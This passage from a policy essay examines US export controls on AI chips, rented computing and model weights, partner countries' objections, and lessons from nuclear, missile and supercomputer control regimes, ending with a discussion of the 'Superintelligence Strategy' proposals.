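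35,000 × 54,000 ≈ 1.9 billion TPP

or more than twice what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed most middle-tier countries over three years.

### Incentives and threats

The Emirati agreements show how Washington can trade chips for safeguards. But under this approach each government negotiates separately, and a small country without the Emirates' money may get a worse deal. A published standard would be fairer. For example, the United States could waive licenses for shipments to any country that checks data center customers, allows surprise inspections and controls re-exports.

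The United States already offers such an exemption for chipmaking equipment and quantum computers. Extending it to data centers would take detailed negotiations, and BIS has become less able to conduct them. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that the bureau has restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings, cut back staff contacts with foreign governments and lost experts who negotiated earlier agreements.

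The remote access rule relies more on threats. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, require new licenses for chips or downgrade their status under American export rules. It can also blacklist the companies involved.

These threats are believable because the November rule already singled out five countries. But they work best on a government that knows about violations and ignores them. Malaysia first has to find out who has the chips, and punishing it for not knowing would do little to help. Import restrictions would also hurt exporters that have nothing to do with data centers.

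### What partners object to

At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch" (National Law Review). The Anthropic order had just done this to two models. Europeans already had similar worries. *A 'Kill Switch' Could Shutter Europe's Access to US Tech. Here's How* (Rudolph, 2025) cites a French minister as saying that three American companies control up to 80% of Europe's cloud market.

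As written, the chip rule limits only what restricted companies can rent and does not affect a French bank, but the US government can change the terms without asking France. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) mentions recent comments by President Trump about restricting American companies' data centers abroad, though it is unclear whether they will lead to a policy.

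Host countries also fear losing investment. Data centers and cloud projects made up about 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026 (RM123.5 billion of RM350.4 billion). The Malaysian bank CIMB estimates that the new rule would reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That case assumes six months of disruption at data centers and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. The loss would be noticeable but not severe in an economy growing at about 5%.

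The cost to individual companies can be much larger. Datasection, the Japanese company that reportedly rents chips to Tencent, cut its revenue forecast for the year to March 2027 by 89%, from ¥162 billion to ¥17 billion. It blamed delays at three data centers and slow progress on other projects. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *美擴大AI管制 日本新雲端龍頭踩雷 台鏈恐受波及* that a large Chinese customer had cut its orders. Both may be true, so the reduction in the forecast does not measure the effect of the American rule.

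The rule's exemption for American companies also puts local operators in Singapore at a disadvantage to Amazon, Google and Microsoft (The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). A Chinese company that can no longer rent chips in Osaka can still rent them in Virginia. The exemption gives partners their best objection, because it makes a security rule look like a way to move business to the United States. Washington could answer that objection by applying the same limit at home, which would probably require Congress to act.

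Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that China's foreign ministry calls the rule "long-arm jurisdiction". Allies have made similar complaints about American control of equipment in their countries. BIS replies that the rule is "a logical extension of existing controls", since it makes little sense to stop a company from buying chips but let it rent them in a neighboring country.

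Malaysia's trade minister seems to accept part of this argument. "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip," Johari said, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. His statement fairly describes a new purchase, but it is less fair to an operator that bought its chips in 2025 under different rules.

### Whether customers are switching to Chinese suppliers

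Many customers have moved toward Chinese models. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models. Even government-backed projects use them, including the Emirati model K2 Think and Singapore's SEA-LION, which both build on Alibaba's Qwen.

These figures don't show that export controls caused the change. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, so it does not represent the whole market. Chinese models, which are cheap and which anyone can download, were also already popular before the Anthropic order. But the order gave foreign customers another reason to prefer a model nobody can switch off.

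There is much less evidence of a shift to Chinese chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend processors, then withdrew the statement. BIS had just warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world might violate American export controls, because Huawei probably made them with American technology. Tan notes that China has too few AI chips to export many.

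Some European customers are looking for cloud providers outside both countries. Rudolph describes a partnership in Luxembourg between a local company, DEEP, and France's OVHcloud to offer services beyond the reach of foreign laws. European ownership offers some protection from American demands for data, but any Nvidia chips the provider uses are still subject to export controls.

A customer can replace an American model in an afternoon, but replacing a data center full of American chips could take years. Controls on model access therefore put American companies' foreign business at greater risk than chip controls do, at least until China can export many more chips of its own.

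### A minimum common rule

A common rule would not have to copy everything in the American one. It could consist of:

- a shared list of AI chips, updated together, with licenses for re-export
- a license for renting more than a set amount of computing power to restricted companies, including in the United States
- a duty on data centers to identify large customers and their owners, and to report them to the local government
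- a license for exporting the unpublished weights of models that pass agreed tests for dangerous abilities, with free movement among participants that store them securely
- inspections, penalties and an agreement to share evidence

Governments could combine the reports to find a customer that rents just under the limit from ten operators in ten countries, which the American rule provides no way to do. They could keep the customer lists confidential and exchange only the names and totals needed to spot such cases.

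Partners would also have to recognize each other's licensing decisions. If the Netherlands licensed a chip rental and the United States then refused a license for the same chips, the Dutch license would have no practical effect. The United States would have to give up some control in return for wider enforcement, and it has shown little sign of wanting to.

### One host that stays out

Suppose the main partners adopt this rule and Chile does not. The company from Shenzhen loses its 5,000 H200s in the Netherlands and looks for a replacement in Santiago. The chips it needs would have

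5,000 × 15,832 ≈ 79 million TPP

or more than six times the American limit. If the Chilean operator still has to buy them, its supplier needs an American license. Chile's absence makes little difference, because the chips are still under US jurisdiction.

A local law matters more if the operator already has the chips. The operator still needs an American license, but it might ignore the requirement. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental would bring in about $88 million a year, or $438 million over five years. The chips cost perhaps $125 million to $150 million, so the operator might make a good profit even after paying for electricity and the building. BIS could blacklist it and cut off new chips, but Chilean police would have no local law under which to shut it down. The number of chips already in Chile would limit the damage.

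The operator could also install Huawei chips. American officials might still claim jurisdiction over the chips, but they could not threaten to cut off supplies to a company that no longer buys from American suppliers. For now, the shortage of Chinese chips limits this option more than any law does.

A single country outside the arrangement may be enough to defeat controls on model weights. Suppose a French company trains a closed model in France and sends a copy to a customer in Chile. The November rule removed US jurisdiction over weights trained abroad on American chips, so US law no longer covers this gap, though it still does for hardware. France could forbid the customer to pass the file on, but if the customer sent it to China anyway, no one could get it back. To prevent this, the participants would have to refuse such exports to Chile or let Chileans use the model only on servers in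 a participating country.

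## What nuclear, missile and supercomputer controls suggest

When governments tried to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and supercomputers, they also faced suppliers that stayed outside the rules. The supercomputer controls are the closest precedent for AI because they restricted who could use a machine as well as who could buy one.

### Nuclear trigger lists

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes large, specialized plants. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them. They also accept safeguards, which are inspections and audits of their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they are promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025) note in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology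 and Peaceful Uses* that members have long argued over how to balance these aims.

In September 1974 a group of exporting countries published a list of equipment and materials that they would supply only under safeguards. It became known as the "trigger list" because exporting a listed item triggers IAEA safeguards (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Each country separately declared that it would apply the list through its own law, without signing a new treaty.

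India had tested a nuclear device that May, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, seven exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which published its own trigger list in 1978. The group's first rules required safeguards on the exported material or the facility that used it, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. A country could therefore admit inspectors to an imported reactor but keep them out of a plant it had built itself.

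Iraq exposed a different weakness when it bought much of what it needed for a secret weapons program from Western companies, including dual-use goods that were not on the trigger list. It had done this as an NPT member with safeguards on all its declared nuclear material. The NSG responded in 1992 with guidelines for dual-use goods, and it closed the older gap by requiring safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material. Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* describes a later catch-all control on unlisted items meant for nuclear explosives.

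In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Export controls are only part of the reason, since alliances, cost and the Non-Proliferation Treaty also discouraged governments from building weapons. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have also applied its rules loosely to friendly countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) notes that Russia and then China exported nuclear equipment to India and Pakistan, although neither buyer had safeguards on all its nuclear activities. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* records that in 2008 the group exempted India from its requirement for such safeguards.

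### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs in the 1970s while working for a Dutch subcontractor of the uranium enrichment company Urenco. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its own bombs, and Khan's network later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Albright and Hinderstein (2005) attribute the A.Q. Khan network's long success to weak export controls and to the suppliers it recruited, some of them in Nuclear Suppliers Group countries. The network also had parts made where officials were not looking for them. A factory in Malaysia, for example, made centrifuge components for Libya. Officials seized the components from a German ship in 2003.

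The Institute for Science and International Security points out that Iran and Libya nearly acquired production-scale enrichment plants while under full safeguards. Neither had the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and inspectors mostly checked sites that governments had declared. A register of data centers would have the same weakness if operators could leave a site out.

Police broke up most of the network. Investigators found digital plans for a nuclear weapon on Swiss members' computers, and the Swiss government destroyed those files without knowing whether other copies existed. A leaked model would be harder to contain, because someone with its weights could run it the same day on a rented server. Libya had the centrifuge designs but still needed thousands of precisely made machines and years of work.

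### Missiles and technical knowledge

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the G7 countries set up in 1987, aims to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. Its strictest category covers rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers, along with their main subsystems. Members usually refuse to export these items, and they never export the factories that make them. They have more discretion over a second category of parts, materials and smaller systems.

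The 500-kilogram limit roughly matched the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. A rocket can fly farther with a lighter load, so officials have to consider what it could do as well as what the seller advertises. Even so, manufacturers design missiles to stay just within the limits. The export version of Russia's Iskander missile carries 480 kilograms for 280 kilometers, much as Nvidia built the H20 chip to fall just below the American limits.

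Members also reinterpret the threshold when it costs them sales. In 2020 the United States wanted to export large drones but could not persuade the other members to relax the rule, so it decided on its own to treat drones that fly slower than 800 kilometers per hour as part of the less sensitive category.

The regime's controls on technology cover "technical data", such as blueprints and manuals, and "technical assistance", such as training and consulting. Emailing a design can therefore count as an export. Information in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt. Each member applies these rules through its own law, and the American list of missile items follows the regime's, according to a 2001 copy of the Export Administration Regulations.

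Governments could treat unpublished weights as technical data in the same way, but open-weight models would fall under the exemption for public information. Enforcement would also be harder than for missiles. Customs officers can find a rocket engine, and satellites can detect a flight test, but investigators normally learn of an engineer's email only if the company reports it or they already suspect someone.

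The Missile Technology Control Regime helped to stop the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq. North Korea never joined the regime, and it sold missiles to Iran, Pakistan and Syria. Those countries then learned to make their own, so one supplier outside the regime did lasting damage.

### The supercomputer agreement with Japan

In the early 1980s, only American and Japanese companies made supercomputers. The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of declassified papers, counts 109 American-made supercomputers worldwide, excluding those at the Defense Department. Officials worried that rivals would use the machines to design nuclear weapons or track submarines.

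Officials saw that blocking computer sales to a country would be futile if its scientists could run their programs on machines elsewhere. In 1984 Japan agreed to add a "no access" clause to its foreign sales. The clause covered nationals of the communist countries, including China, that were targeted by CoCom, the Western allies' Cold War export control group.

The United States had no such rule at home, where 65 of the 109 machines were located. Scientists from the targeted countries had spent hundreds of hours on American supercomputers, and two privately owned machines rented time to any customer. Japan, meanwhile, had refused about three dozen visa applications to enforce the clause.

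In August 1985, American agencies debated whether to use visas to ban foreign visitors from accessing supercomputers, allow exceptions, or monitor what the visitors ran. The National Science Foundation said there were too many remote terminals to secure them all. The agencies postponed a decision on university and private machines until they had consulted universities.

The papers warn that the partnership with Japan and West Germany would be hard to maintain without at least a ban on government machines. The remote access rule has left the same gap at home.

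The Korea Economic Institute (2026) argues that governments developed multilateral controls on the assumption that strategic technologies physically cross borders. That is true of most of these controls, but governments were already trying to control remote use four decades ago, in the supercomputer agreement.

### Security plans for buyers

Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) lists the safeguards that BIS, under its earlier name, could require before a supercomputer left the country. The buyer might have to:

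- log all use, keep the logs for at least a year and have security staff inspect them daily
- let the staff inspect any program and stop it while it was running
- get American permission before connecting outside computers or remote terminals
- pay for quarterly audits by an independent consultant
- refuse access to nationals of seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, and do no work on their behalf

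If the license allowed remote terminals, each one needed the same physical security as the computer center and could use only a small part of the machine. Commercial buyers could let nationals of the seven countries use ready-made software but not write their own programs. The rule no longer excluded Chinese nationals.

In guidance archived in 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security continued to ask applicants whether anyone would use the computer remotely, where those people were and how much access they would have. The buyer's security plan might need an addendum for each remote site whose users could run any program they liked. The Export Administration Regulations' *Unique Application and Submission Requirements* still required security plans in August 2026 for high-performance computers going to certain countries. In Japan, Osaka University warns that a foreigner's use of its supercomputer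 may fall under security export controls.

BIS could impose these limits because they were conditions of a hardware license, even though it advised in 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export.

The rules do not show how often officials imposed the strictest safeguards or whether buyers obeyed them. Outside checks were weak. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006) reports that China allowed no inspections after delivery until 1998. In 1997 a Chinese military research institute acquired a Sun Microsystems computer without a license, and the computer went back to the United States that November. Russia evaded the rules to install 16 IBM computers at a nuclear weapons laboratory, then moved them to a commercial center after two years of negotiations.

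### Seven increases in eleven years

At first the United States and Japan controlled about ten computers by name. In 1991 they adopted a general threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops). Fitzwater (1991), the White House press secretary, announced that they would consult each other before each export to a country of concern. The two governments also hoped to recruit European governments whose companies were entering the market.

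| Announced | Limit in Mtops | What the limit covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | All supercomputers |
| 1993 | 1,500 | All supercomputers |
| 1995 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia |
| 1999 | 12,300 | The same buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | The same buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | The same buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same buyers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same buyers |

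The limit rose 974-fold, doubling about every 13 months. If BIS raised its threshold for rented AI chips at that pace, 12 million TPP would become about 44 million in two years. That is only a third of the 130 million needed to keep up with the world's AI computing power if it continues to grow at its recent rate.

Officials had little choice about most of the increases. By 2004 a new desktop computer could perform 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, so the 1995 limit would have covered many ordinary office machines. Sales also mattered. The United States wanted a limit of 2,000 Mtops in 1993, but Japan accepted only 1,500. According to Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (1995), an opinion article, the State Department then proposed ending the agreement unless Japan loosened its controls. The United States was pushing for more exports in this case, whereas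 allies usually complain that American controls are too strict.

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) proposed a test for such thresholds in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the US government. A useful threshold must be above the performance of machines too common to control and below what important military work requires. In mid-1995 they put the uncontrollable level at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. One group of military applications began at about 7,000 and another at about 10,000, which left some room for a threshold. But they expected the uncontrollable level to pass 16,000 before 2000, so buyers would soon be able to do the less demanding work in both groups on uncontrolled machines.

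Buyers could also link several weaker computers. *Export Controls*, a December 2000 report from GAO, Congress's audit agency, called the system "ineffective" because it controlled individual machines and could not prevent this. The remote access rule avoids only part of this problem, because it adds up chips across linked data centers but not across unrelated operators.

The Stanford test gives different results for training and running AI models. Training a frontier model can take 100,000 chips, far more than a buyer can easily collect unnoticed, so there is room for a threshold. Running one copy of a large open-weight model takes about eight H200s, with a combined 127,000 TPP. A threshold that low would be unworkable because it would cover every business with a single AI server.

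### Which conditions carry over to AI

All three sets of controls depended on a small number of suppliers. Scarce material and large plants that inspectors could visit also helped nuclear controls, and visible flight tests helped missile controls. The supercomputer agreement covered so few machines that officials could consider each sale. Goodman and colleagues found few cases of rivals covertly obtaining Western supercomputers during the Cold War, when the allies broadly agreed on the threat.

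NSG customers had a reason to cooperate because accepting safeguards gave them access to reactors and fuel. The supercomputer agreement assured American and Japanese companies that their main competitor faced similar rules. The MTCR offered less, which may be one reason North Korea had little interest in following it.

| Condition | AI chips | Rented computing | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Yes | Many operators, but few sources of chips | Few for the best closed models, many for open ones |
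| Scarce input | Yes, especially advanced memory and chipmaking machines | Yes, while chips are scarce | No, copying is nearly free |
| Observable facilities | Large data centers, but not single servers | Operators can see use, governments mostly cannot | No |
| Shared view of the threat | Partly | Very little | Partly, for terrorism and cyberattacks |
| Benefits for members | Easier access to chips | Few so far, and host countries may lose investment | Possible access to closed models |

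Chips are the closest match to nuclear material, but the comparison fails for small quantities. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors try to detect the loss of that much. Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue is equivalent to sales of about 2.5 million chips. To stop someone from running one stolen model, inspectors would have to notice eight missing chips, or about one in 300,000. They could realistically notice the loss of 100,000 chips, which is enough for a large training run and 4% of a quarter's sales.

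Rented computing meets the conditions mainly because it needs chips. If China began exporting its own chips in large numbers, data centers could serve restricted companies without American ones, much as North Korea supplied missiles outside the MTCR. Closed-model weights have few legitimate holders, but no regime could count the copies after a leak.

### Superintelligence Strategy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes nonproliferation for AI but does not rely on it to restrain superpowers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

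They expect the great powers to deter each other. A state that seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI would risk having rivals sabotage its project, by cyberattack or by striking its data centers. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Nonproliferation is for terrorists and other rogue actors, whom such threats may not deter, and it has three parts:

- **Compute security:** governments track advanced chips and stop smuggling, as they do for fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons.
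- **Information security:** developers and governments protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft.
- **AI security:** companies build in measures to detect and refuse dangerous requests, as DNA synthesis companies screen orders for known pathogens.

The strategy argues that every country has an interest in keeping AI weapons from terrorists. If so, the United States and China could cooperate on this while competing over everything else.

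Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject nonproliferation as a general policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that governments cannot enforce it for long as the knowledge spreads and costs fall, and that keeping AI in a few hands creates single points of failure. They would rather make society resilient, for example by improving cyber defenses.

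The first part of this argument is strong for models with equivalents that are already free to download, but weaker for frontier training, which still depends on scarce chips. Governments can also do both, since a delay gives defenders time to prepare. The danger of concentration is harder to answer, because the June order against Anthropic showed that one government could cut off defenders around the world from a model.

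Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would require a state to know how close its rival was to a decisive advantage, but software progress inside a laboratory is much harder to see than a missile silo. A state that guessed wrong might attack an ordinary data center. Chip tracking would help states judge the size of a project but not how well its training methods worked.

### Nonproliferation or rivalry

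Critics also object that the American controls are really a means of competing with China. Much about the rules supports this objection. A game developer from Shenzhen may need a license to rent chips, while a new Norwegian company that nobody has vetted can rent thousands without one. The United States has also licensed H200 sales to China and charged a 25% tariff on them, whereas no government would sell plutonium to a rival on those terms.

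Defenders of the controls can reply that the Chinese military is one of the dangerous users they have in mind, and that Beijing can compel Chinese companies to cooperate with it. Nuclear controls were never neutral either, as they let five countries keep their weapons, and India's exemption owed much to its friendship with Washington. The supercomputer agreement served both purposes, restricting Cold War rivals as well as countries that had refused to sign the NPT.

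This reply shows that a control can be useful even when governments adopt it for mixed motives, but the present rules still aren't a nonproliferation regime, because they offer China nothing for complying and do little to identify dangerous customers from other countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* avoids much of the objection by treating terrorists separately from superpowers, but the objection would apply again if a government used the proposed chip-tracking system mainly against China.

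Rivals have cooperated on export controls before. Neither side in the Cold War wanted more countries to get nuclear weapons, so the Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) even while it was building thousands of warheads aimed at the other founders. China has a similar reason to keep the most dangerous AI abilities from terrorists. Its cooperation would matter because Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models.
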